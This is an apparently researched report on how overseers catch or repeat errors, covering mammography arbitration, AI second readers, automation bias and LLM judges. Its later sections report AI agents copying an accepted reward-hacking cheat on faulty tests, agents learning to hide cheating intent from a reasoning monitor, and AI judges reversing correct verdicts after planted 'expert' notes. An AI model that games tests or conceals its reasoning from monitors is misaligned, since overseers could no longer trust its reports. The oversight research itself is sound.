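A Dutch study published in 2015 measured the errors of arbitration more directly. A third radiologist reviewed the disagreements from 84,927 screens. The programme had already recalled the women whose screens were disputed, so the researchers knew which of them had cancer and could work out what would have happened if the third radiologist had decided.

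| | Blinded, no arbitration | Blinded, with arbitration | Not blinded, no arbitration | Not blinded, with arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.4% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Sensitivity | 83.2% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 72.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Recalled women with cancer | 22.3% | 31.2% | 23.2% | 27.5% |

After blinded reading, arbitration would have avoided about 16 false alarms for every cancer it missed. The study concluded that avoiding these false alarms did not justify the loss of sensitivity. The loss after non-blinded reading was smaller and not statistically significant. One reason may be that disagreements accounted for 57% of recalls after blinded reading but only 29% after non-blinded reading, so the arbiter had fewer chances to dismiss a cancer.

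Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004) warned in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* that panels may miss some lesions that later prove malignant. A programme can reduce this risk by limiting what the arbiter may dismiss. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues found in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader* that arbitrating only disagreements over low-suspicion lesions reduced recalls without reducing sensitivity.

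### An AI that flags more cancers than arbiters accept

Britain's shortage of radiologists has led researchers to test whether AI can replace the second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's mammography system with the human readers who originally assessed the mammograms of 115,973 women at five British screening services. The study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next screen. By this demanding standard, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The AI also flagged more women, 6.5% compared with 5.5%.

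The AI flagged 25% of the cancers that later became interval cancers. It marked the correct breast in 88% of these and the exact lesion in 58%. Kelly and colleagues calculated that, before arbitration, the AI and one human reader would together flag 18–20% more cancers than two human readers. Arbitration could remove much of this gain, because a flag leads to an earlier diagnosis only if the arbiter agrees to recall the woman.

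Warren and colleagues tested what arbiters would do. They used the records of 45,602 women from two London centres, having started with 50,000 and excluded those whom the AI could not assess or whose records were inadequate. They paired the first reader's original decision with either the original second reader's or the AI's, then selected cases for arbitration by each centre's own rule. One centre arbitrated disagreements, and the other arbitrated every case that either reader flagged.

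Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. They first looked at the mammograms, including any from the previous screen, and then at the original readers' opinions. In the AI cases, they saw the first reader's notes and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. The AI gave no reasons or confidence scores. The pairs' decisions did not affect the women's care.

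Overall, screening performed about equally well with an AI or a human as the second reader. After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers, while specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% with two human readers. The study's non-inferiority test allowed the AI arrangement to be up to 5 percentage points worse. That is a loose limit for specificity in a programme that recalls about 4% of women, but the observed differences slightly favoured the AI.

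The AI arrangement needed 46% fewer initial human readings, after allowing for women whose images the AI could not process. Arbitrations rose by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time would still fall by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other.

The similar overall results conceal a large difference in how many cancers the arbiters dismissed. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

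| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: recalled | Human and AI: flagged | Human and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Before the next screen | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

The AI arrangement initially flagged 70 more cancers than the two humans, but arbitration cut that lead to nine. The pairs dismissed 117 cancers in the AI arrangement, including 93 that the AI had flagged. Of these 93, doctors had originally found 13 at the same screen, 28 as interval cancers and 52 at the next screen.

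The arbiters also made errors when no AI was involved. The original programme had recalled all 352 women whose cancers it found at this screen. When the study's pairs of arbiters reconsidered the same mammograms with the same human opinions, they decided not to recall 26 of these women. They may have been less careful because nothing depended on their decisions, or some of the original arbiters' decisions may have been close calls that another panel would decide differently.

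### Were the arbiters unreasonable?

In Google's own account of the research, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) write that panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI's correct recall decisions on the 93 cancers. They call for research on building experts' trust and making the AI's results easier to explain. But a recall decision counts as "correct" here if the woman had cancer or later received a diagnosis, whether or not the AI had found the cancer.

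For 84 of the 93 women, Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's boxes with the location of the cancer:

- in 24 women, the AI marked the cancer and nothing else;
- in 20, it marked the cancer and also other areas;
- in four women with more than one cancer, it marked one and missed another;
- in 36, it did not mark the cancer.

So in 43% of these women, the boxes the arbiters looked at were in the wrong place. It is reasonable to dismiss such a box based on what it contains, even if the woman has cancer elsewhere.

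The AI also flagged 3,124 women who remained free of cancer, and the arbiters correctly dismissed 2,307 of them. Including the 93 women whose cancers they wrongly dismissed, the arbiters dismissed 2,400 AI flags and were right 96% of the time. Recalling all 2,400 women would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%, with 25 false alarms for every cancer found, or more than 40 if tests found only the cancers that the AI had marked. Of the women the arbiters did recall, one in five had cancer.

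These figures support the arbiters' caution, but not their ability to pick out the early cancers. At the centre that arbitrated every flagged case, the pairs using the AI recalled 15 of the 63 flagged women whose cancers doctors found only later (24%), and about 25% of the flagged women who stayed free of cancer. On these cases, the arbiters did no better than choosing a quarter of the women at random. By contrast, they recalled about 91% of the flagged women whose cancers the programme had originally found at that screen.

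This comparison is somewhat unfair to the arbiters. The later cancers are by definition ones the original programme missed, so an ordinary expert would recognise few of them. But they are also the cancers for which a more sensitive AI could make the most difference.

The arbiters could consult earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use and which were available for three quarters of the 93 women. When there was an earlier mammogram, the arbiters reported that it affected their decision in 66% of cases. A lesion that has not changed in three years is usually less worrying, though some cancers grow slowly. The AI also drew an average of 1.27 wrong boxes on the images of the 93 women, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. The additional wrong boxes may have made its correct ones less convincing.

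Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. The readers' training included a 10-minute video and 100 examples with known outcomes. Afterwards, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, and 12 considered it unreliable when earlier images were available. More trust might not have helped, because the readers might also have accepted more false alarms.

The AI's false-alarm rate may not stay constant either. In a separate trial at two London services, Kelly and colleagues ran the system on new mammograms without showing the results to the readers. It initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two services, two to three times as many as the first human readers did, and the researchers had to change its threshold. Newer mammography machines and changes in the readers' behaviour probably contributed to the difference.

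### Reviewing AI flags after a negative result

Another approach keeps both human readers and uses the AI to check for cancers they missed. If the ordinary process ends with no recall but the AI flags the woman, experts look again. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, which tested this approach on 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. The original readers and arbiters did not see the AI's opinion. Two or three senior readers then reviewed its additional flags and were told to recall women even for subtle changes that might be cancer.

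*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar arrangement at four Hungarian sites. Three experts each reviewed every additional flag during an extended pilot, and one expert did so in live use. In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), AI flags went to the ordinary consensus meeting, where the two readers and a programme director could see the AI's results.

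| Study | Cancers from double reading | Extra cases from the AI | Extra women recalled | Extra cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries and colleagues, Scotland | 106 | 1,345 | 55 | 11 |
| Ng and colleagues, extended pilot | 126 | 1,024 | 22 | 13 |
| Ng and colleagues, live use | 238 | 1,186 | 48 | 11 |
| Lehnen and colleagues, Germany | 105 | 861 | 149 | 10 |

The reviewers dismissed most flags in every study, but their reviews still increased the number of cancers found by 5–10%. In GEMINI, arbiters had dismissed four of the 11 extra cancers before the AI prompted another look. A second review can therefore correct an arbiter's error as well as one made by both readers.

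A wrong dismissal does less harm when the AI's review follows a negative result than when the AI replaces a human reader. In the first case, the woman keeps the result she already had, and the programme keeps every cancer that double reading found. In the second, the programme loses the replaced reader's flags and gains only the AI flags that the arbiters accept. In the German results, the AI missed 13 cancers that human readers found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type, while all nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a type that usually grows more slowly.

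The instructions may also have mattered. GEMINI's reviewers had explicit permission to act on subtle signs, while the arbiters in the London study followed their normal practice. No study has separated the effect of this instruction from that of keeping both human readers, and the two studies also used different AI systems.

In GEMINI, 63% of the additional reviews took 30 seconds or less. Reviewers recalled fewer than 1% of the women whose images they examined this quickly, compared with 31% of those whose images they examined for more than two minutes. An obviously harmless area takes less time to dismiss, so the short reviews are not evidence of carelessness. The most common reason reviewers gave for not recalling a woman was that nothing had changed since her previous mammogram. They found three of the 11 extra cancers in the quick reviews.

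A stricter AI threshold would have cut the additional reviews from 1,345 to 896 in GEMINI and from 1,186 to 457 in Hungarian live use, while keeping ten of the 11 extra cancers in each. GEMINI also simulated a workflow in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both saw no reason to recall. Combined with the additional reviews, this workflow could reduce human readings by up to 31% and still find all 11 extra cancers.

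We cannot tell from these three studies how often the additional reviewers were wrong to dismiss a flag, only how many otherwise missed cancers they caught and how many false alarms they raised. GEMINI does not yet have data on interval cancers, and Ng and colleagues followed the women for only two to nine months. The German study counted a woman as free of cancer if the consensus meeting did not recall her.

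### When the arbiter is less sensitive than the readers

If a case needs a flag and then the arbiter's approval, the sensitivity of the whole chain is

chain sensitivity = share of cancers flagged × share of flagged cancers recalled

In the London study, counting the agreed recalls that skipped arbitration at one centre, this gives:

two humans: 55.7% × 86.1% = 48.0%

human and AI: 65.4% × 75.3% = 49.2%

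The AI arrangement flagged more cancers, but the programme would have recalled a smaller share of those it flagged. If that share had stayed at 86.1%, the chain's sensitivity would have risen to 56.3%. The share fell because the arbiters did not recognise most of the additional cancers, so arbitration removed nearly all of the benefit.

An arbiter with the final say over every flag also limits how many cases the whole chain can catch. Suppose an arbiter would recognise only 50 of 100 cancers when they are flagged. Even if the first decision-maker flags all 100, the arbiter will confirm only 50. Once the first decision-maker flags those 50, finding more cancers cannot help, and if it also raises more false alarms, the arbiter has more work and more reason to distrust the flags.

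The limit can be worth accepting when false alarms have serious consequences, since an arbiter's main purpose is to dismiss them. It becomes a problem if a developer measures improvement in the AI alone and assumes the AI and arbiter together will improve as much.

Better information could raise the limit. Warren and colleagues suggest including earlier mammograms in the AI's analysis, showing the AI's confidence in each box, and telling arbiters which flags turned out to be cancer. They also mention recalling women directly when the AI is very confident, so arbiters could no longer dismiss those flags. The Norwegian researchers suggest screening dismissed women again after one year instead of two, so that a later image can resolve some of the doubt.

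British researchers are now planning how to handle these disagreements in EDITH, a trial of several AI tools at 30 sites. In an article by O'Hare for Imperial College London, the radiologist Fiona Gilbert says the arbitration results will help the researchers decide what to do when the AI flags a woman whom a human reader considers healthy.

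## Should the overseer see the first answer?

Overseers agree with an earlier answer more often when they can see it, even if it is wrong. The effect is modest when the second human reader of a mammogram sees the first reader's answer, but it can be much larger when radiologists or AI judges see a wrong answer from a machine or a supposed expert. Hiding the first answer keeps the second opinion independent, but it also withholds an answer that is sometimes right.

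### Copied recalls in English breast screening

Radiologists call it an alliterative error when a second reader repeats the first reader's mistake. M. J. Smith introduced the term in a 1967 monograph on diagnostic radiology. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Smith thought that radiologists who read earlier results before forming their own view tend to adopt the same position. They may then overlook the same abnormality or exaggerate the same harmless finding.

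The paper looked for this tendency in the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English centres. The reporting software can hide the first reader's opinion and show the word "Entered" instead, and it did so for 34% of the women.

| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader disagreed when the first wanted a recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
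| Positive predictive value | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Sensitivity, counting interval cancers within three years | 82.4% | 82.6% |

When a second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, the harm at most centres is that the case skips the arbiter, who might have decided against recall. First readers wanted to recall 39,407 women whose second reader could see that decision. If those second readers had disagreed as often as second readers who couldn't see it, about 2,200 more cases would have gone to an arbiter.

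Second readers did not seem to copy decisions to clear a woman. When the first reader cleared a woman at her first screen, the second reader had an estimated 2.3% chance of wanting to recall her, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. This also counts against the idea that second readers at unblinded centres were more inclined to recall women in general, since they would then have wanted to recall more of the cleared women too.

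The differences in recall rate and positive predictive value are harder to interpret. First readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%). Most centres used only one of the two methods, and those that blinded their second readers may have had more experienced staff or a different population. First readers may also behave differently when they expect a colleague to see their decision.

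At the six centres that used both methods, women were also less likely to be recalled after blinded reading. Differences between centres are therefore a less likely explanation, but readers at these centres could choose when to switch blinding on, so the two groups of women may still have differed.

### The Dutch comparison

Between July 2009 and July 2011, a screening programme in the south of the Netherlands made a fairer comparison by alternating monthly between blinded and unblinded reading. Over 87,487 screens, blinded reading had higher sensitivity (83% compared with 76%), as already seen in the Dutch arbitration figures. For every 1,000 women, it found 0.9 more cancers at screening and was followed by 0.6 fewer interval cancers, but it led to 4.4 more recalls. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the difference in cancers found at screening was not.

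The Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged, so copying a recall could not change the result. The lost sensitivity most likely came from second readers who were less willing to flag a woman after seeing that a colleague had cleared her. English second readers showed no such reluctance. The difference may arise because a Dutch second reader who flagged a cleared woman overruled the first reader, whereas in England the same flag only sent the case to an arbiter.

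The rule for settling disagreements affects what blinding achieves. Where either reader can trigger a recall, blinding mainly increases both the cancers found and the false alarms. Where an arbiter decides, blinding gives the arbiter more false alarms to dismiss, and any gain in cancers found is too small to confirm with the English data.

### The case for showing the first opinion

Copying is less harmful if the first reader is better than the second. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* examined 83,265 cases read by 11 people in north-east Scotland, where second readers do not see the first reader's opinion unless they choose to. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did than with colleagues who had less. Of the ten readers the researchers could test, four agreed with the same partners at different rates depending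 on who had read first, which should not happen if the readings are fully independent.

Pairs of readers who agreed more often did not find significantly fewer cancers or recall significantly more women, but this is weak evidence that copying is harmless. The service found 712 cancers, an average of fewer than nine per pair of readers, and the study did not include interval cancers, so it could easily have missed a loss as large as the Dutch one. The records also did not show which second readers had looked at the first opinion.

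Still, showing the first opinion has benefits. The Scottish researchers suggest letting newly qualified readers see an experienced colleague's decisions to learn from them. Agreement also saves work, since a pair with a kappa of 0.8 would send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbiter than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. Blinding also has a downside for some women without cancer. *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred* (2015), which followed up the Dutch recalls, found more biopsies overall after blinded reading, and more with a benign result.

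### Radiologists who see a wrong AI suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each time, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

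| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not describe how radiologists respond to AI in ordinary practice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI was simulated and had a high error rate. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestion, so the drop of up to 60 percentage points combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

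A later study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a real AI product. Ten British screening readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged them again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these images, which suggests that the readers searched less thoroughly because the AI gave no warning.

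Readers raised fewer false alarms with AI even on normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, which is the opposite of what automation bias would lead us to expect. Their specificity on 14 such cases rose from 21% to 39%. On one of these images, where the AI's marks had suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them.

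Both changes mean fewer recalls. Since everyone read without AI first, some of the drop could reflect a more cautious second round, and only a group that read twice without AI could rule this out. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers call their work a pilot study and advise developers to reduce missed cancers before false alarms, which readers can dismiss. They also warn against simply adding more marks, since readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

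Experience may offer more protection in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%.

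AI advice can also improve readings overall. *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, a report by the Radiological Society of North America, describes 12 radiologists who read images from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the radiologists were more accurate and spent more time looking at areas with real lesions. The study by Taib and colleagues deliberately included many AI errors, so it can measure the harm of a wrong suggestion but not whether the tool helps on balance.

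Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that radiologists search the image and form their own reading before they open the AI's. Pesapane calls this the easiest available protection against anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to drift towards a value seen beforehand.

### AI judges that find the evidence and then defer

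Developers increasingly use AI models to judge whether an agent has completed its task. Some of these judges can check the result themselves by running code or inspecting files. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability protects them from a misleading first opinion.

Researchers asked four models to judge work from five sets of tasks, three times without an earlier opinion and three times with one, and took the majority verdict from each set of three. The earlier opinion was a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and was confident about the result. The note always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached alone. On some combinations of model and task, the judge reversed up to 40% of its correct verdicts after seeing the note.

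In one case, the judge had to check whether an agent had moved a database correctly. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but failed the agent anyway because the supposed expert had failed it. In 67% of harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, the judge similarly reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert's note. The two smaller models more often stopped checking early or made up evidence.

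The Claude judges' verdicts changed more often on cases where they took more checking steps. Harder cases may need more steps and also leave more room for doubt, so this does not prove that checking makes a judge easier to sway. But it does suggest that telling a judge to investigate further may not be enough to keep it from being swayed.

In a separate test with Sonnet 4.6, the wording of the note strongly affected the judge's verdicts. A claim that an error was present influenced the judge much more than an instruction to check for one. The effect was largest when the claim came from a domain expert and smallest when it came from an earlier AI judge, and "definitely" had more influence than "might". Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about 10% of correct verdicts. This is a problem for escalation because an overconfident first decision-maker's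 errors are the hardest for the overseer to reject.

On four of the five sets of tasks, false reports of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false reports of success did. Mammogram readers in England likewise copied recalls but not clearances.

Earlier scores have a similar effect. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to mark 20 fixed texts out of 5. Some requests described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from scores below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower average marks in response to these requests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average mark fell by 0.7 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points.

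The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on real decisions from a system that checks marketing messages. A weaker classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them when it could not see the wrong label, but only 25 when it could. On 219 other messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68% when the researchers showed it a wrong label.

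### When does showing the answer reduce errors?

Seeing the first answer can also help the overseer correct a mistake. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet 4.6 reversed 18% of its correct verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones after seeing the contradicting note. Across the study, about a third of the helpful reversals came from a real check that the judge had previously skipped. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful reversals to 5% and helpful ones to 12%.

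We can use these percentages to estimate when an overseer should see the first answer. Suppose two judges err independently on 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the overseer's answer always replaces the first. Seeing the first answer matters only when the two would otherwise disagree. In those cases, an overseer who sees it corrects 18% fewer wrong answers but also replaces 30% fewer correct answers with wrong ones.

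| | Both judges 90% right | First decision-maker 80% right, overseer 95% right |
|---|---|---|
| Rescues with the answer hidden | 90 | 190 |
| Wrongful overrides with the answer hidden | 90 | 40 |
| Rescues lost by showing it | 16 | 34 |
| Wrongful overrides prevented by showing it | 27 | 12 |
| Errors with the answer hidden | 100 | 50 |
| Errors with the answer shown | 89 | 72 |
| Errors with the answer shown and a warning | 94 | 55 |

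Showing the overseer the first answer reduces errors only if, without seeing it, the overseer would make fewer than 1.67 rescues for each wrongful override (30% divided by 18%). So the more an overseer improves on the first decision-maker, the stronger the case for hiding the first answer.

The exact threshold will vary, because the percentages come from one model and from notes presented as an expert's. A less authoritative first answer would probably cause fewer reversals of both kinds.

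Warning the overseer to ignore the first answer is not reliable either. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier evaluations removed the average loss of accuracy on the correctly labelled messages, but did not reduce the effect of an earlier score on the one text they used to test the warning. Asking the model to reason step by step made that effect larger. They conclude that leaving out the earlier score is the most direct safeguard.

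### Hiding who gave the answer

A developer can show the overseer an answer without revealing its author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how naming an author affects ratings, using material that carried no trace of a model's writing style. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated sets on a seven-point scale. The models rated a set about 0.4 points higher when it was labelled as their own choice than when it was labelled as another language model's, and it made no difference whether the label was true. Without labels, there was no clear sign that models favoured their own choices after the researchers accounted for quality and for how strictly each model marked.

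Naming the author has less consistent effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to mark four documents out of 10, changing only the name in the filename, such as "Document_from_Claude". The average effects were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points, and the models did not consistently favour their own developer. But larger effects in opposite directions partly cancelled out in these averages. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked one document 0.56 points lower and another 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude rather than rival models.

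A developer who checked only the average could conclude that names don't matter, even though names might decide individual cases near a pass mark. The judge's stated reasons may not reveal their influence. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) proposes that a judge should either ignore a label such as "expert" or "human" or acknowledge that the label changed its verdict.

### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

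Agents can also pick up mistakes from each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the main experiments, most of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

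When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

These results do not show that overseers copy wrong verdicts. The agents who copied were working on the same problem and could use the cheat to pass, and nobody had asked them to judge it. The one experiment with an AI reviewer suggests the opposite, since the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. The agents were the same model as the reviewer, yet 59 of the 172 who then saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. Vaid did not test whether a reviewer would follow another reviewer's mistaken approval.

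The experiments show that an overseer's mistake can spread if other agents see the approval. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

### When the first decision-maker writes the summary

An overseer who reads only a summary of a long task depends on the first decision-maker for both the answer and the evidence. The summary can influence the overseer by stating a conclusion, as the notes in Brown and colleagues' experiment did. It can also leave out the fact that would have exposed a mistake, and the overseer, unlike the judges in that experiment, cannot inspect the finished work.

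If the summaries an overseer sees omit evidence, it can add more errors than it corrects. In the example of two judges who are each right on 900 of 1,000 cases, the overseer could correct 90 of the first decision-maker's 100 errors. Suppose the summaries leave out the decisive evidence for 40 of those errors, and the overseer accepts the first answer in all 40. It can then correct only 54 of the other 60. If it still wrongly overrides 90 right answers, always adopting its verdict adds 36 errors overall. Unlike correlated errors, omissions can reduce the number of corrections without reducing the number of wrongful overrides.

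There is evidence that training can teach agents to conceal what an overseer is looking for. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading an agent's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, agents under strong pressure to score well kept cheating, but their reasoning no longer revealed that they intended to. A developer who rewards agents for summaries that win an overseer's approval could create the same incentive, although such summaries differ from an agent's reasoning.

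There is only indirect evidence on how strongly an agent's own account sways a judge. The misleading verdict had roughly half as much effect when Brown and colleagues placed it among the agent's own messages instead of in the judge's instructions. A summary might have more influence than a single message in a long record, because it shapes everything the overseer reads.

A short summary can also pass on less of a bad example than the full conversation does. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem after seeing an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

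A developer can limit both problems by giving the overseer the original record and asking for a verdict before showing it the summary, the order Pesapane recommends to radiologists. The overseer can then read the summary and revise its verdict. The developer could compare the two verdicts on cases where the right answer is known, to measure how often the overseer corrects a mistake after reading the summary and how often it abandons a right answer.

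## Do AI models make the same mistakes as each other and as people?

Language models make many of the same mistakes, even when different companies built them, and the most accurate models have the most correlated errors. People's errors overlap less with a model's, so a person can catch mistakes that a second model would repeat. But people lose much of that advantage when a model helps them, and researchers have had mixed success predicting when to trust the person over the model.

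### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One, Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other, run by the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

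Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both erred at random would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same answer 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

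These percentages leave out how often two models err on the same question, so they are not values of phi. They matter most when an overseer gives its own answer to an open-ended question, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always identical. If the wrong answers differ, the disagreement at least shows that something is wrong, but identical wrong answers look like confirmation.

Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models predicted how much their mistakes overlapped. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their mistakes overlapped about 13.5 points more than those of two average models. On Hugging Face, high accuracy added about 5 points, a shared developer 6.6 and a shared architecture 7.6. Choosing an overseer from another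 company therefore removes only part of the overlap.

The questions may explain part of why more accurate models share more of their errors. Accurate models make few errors, and many of these may be on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error.

Shared errors also distort how models grade each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high, especially those from the same developer, because errors they shared with the grading model counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the grading model had made a mistake.

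### Similarity after allowing for accuracy

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similarity measure that corrects for this. The measure uses the same formula as kappa but calculates observed and chance agreement differently.

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose at random using the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has n options, then:

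chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. When two equally accurate judges give definite yes-or-no answers, this measure equals phi.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because a model that answers well will resemble a good judge. But with accuracy controlled for, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was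 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

The researchers also compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty did not seem to explain the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that using a different architecture may not be enough to avoid it. The study cannot prove that similarity causes judges' favouritism. Testing that would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which is still an unsolved problem.

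### Nine judges, but about two effective votes

Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main experiment, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the most common choice among 100 people who had judged the same pair.

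The average correlation (phi) between two judges was 0.391, so the nine judges' votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs, on questions about which of two explanations is more plausible, and on choices between two chatbot replies.

| Task | Phi | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
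| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Explanations | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Chatbot replies | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The last column favors single judges, because Kohli used the known answers to identify the best one, which was not the same model on every task. On the main set, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel gained 4.5 percentage points over a judge picked at random. A panel can therefore help a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. A developer with enough known answers to find the best judge would do as well or better using that judge alone, with a ninth as many calls.

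All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Their accuracy on the other pairs was 63.1%, so unanimous answers were more reliable. But 29 of the unanimous answers were wrong, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have made almost no unanimous errors. On another 22 pairs, all nine were wrong but did not all give the same answer.

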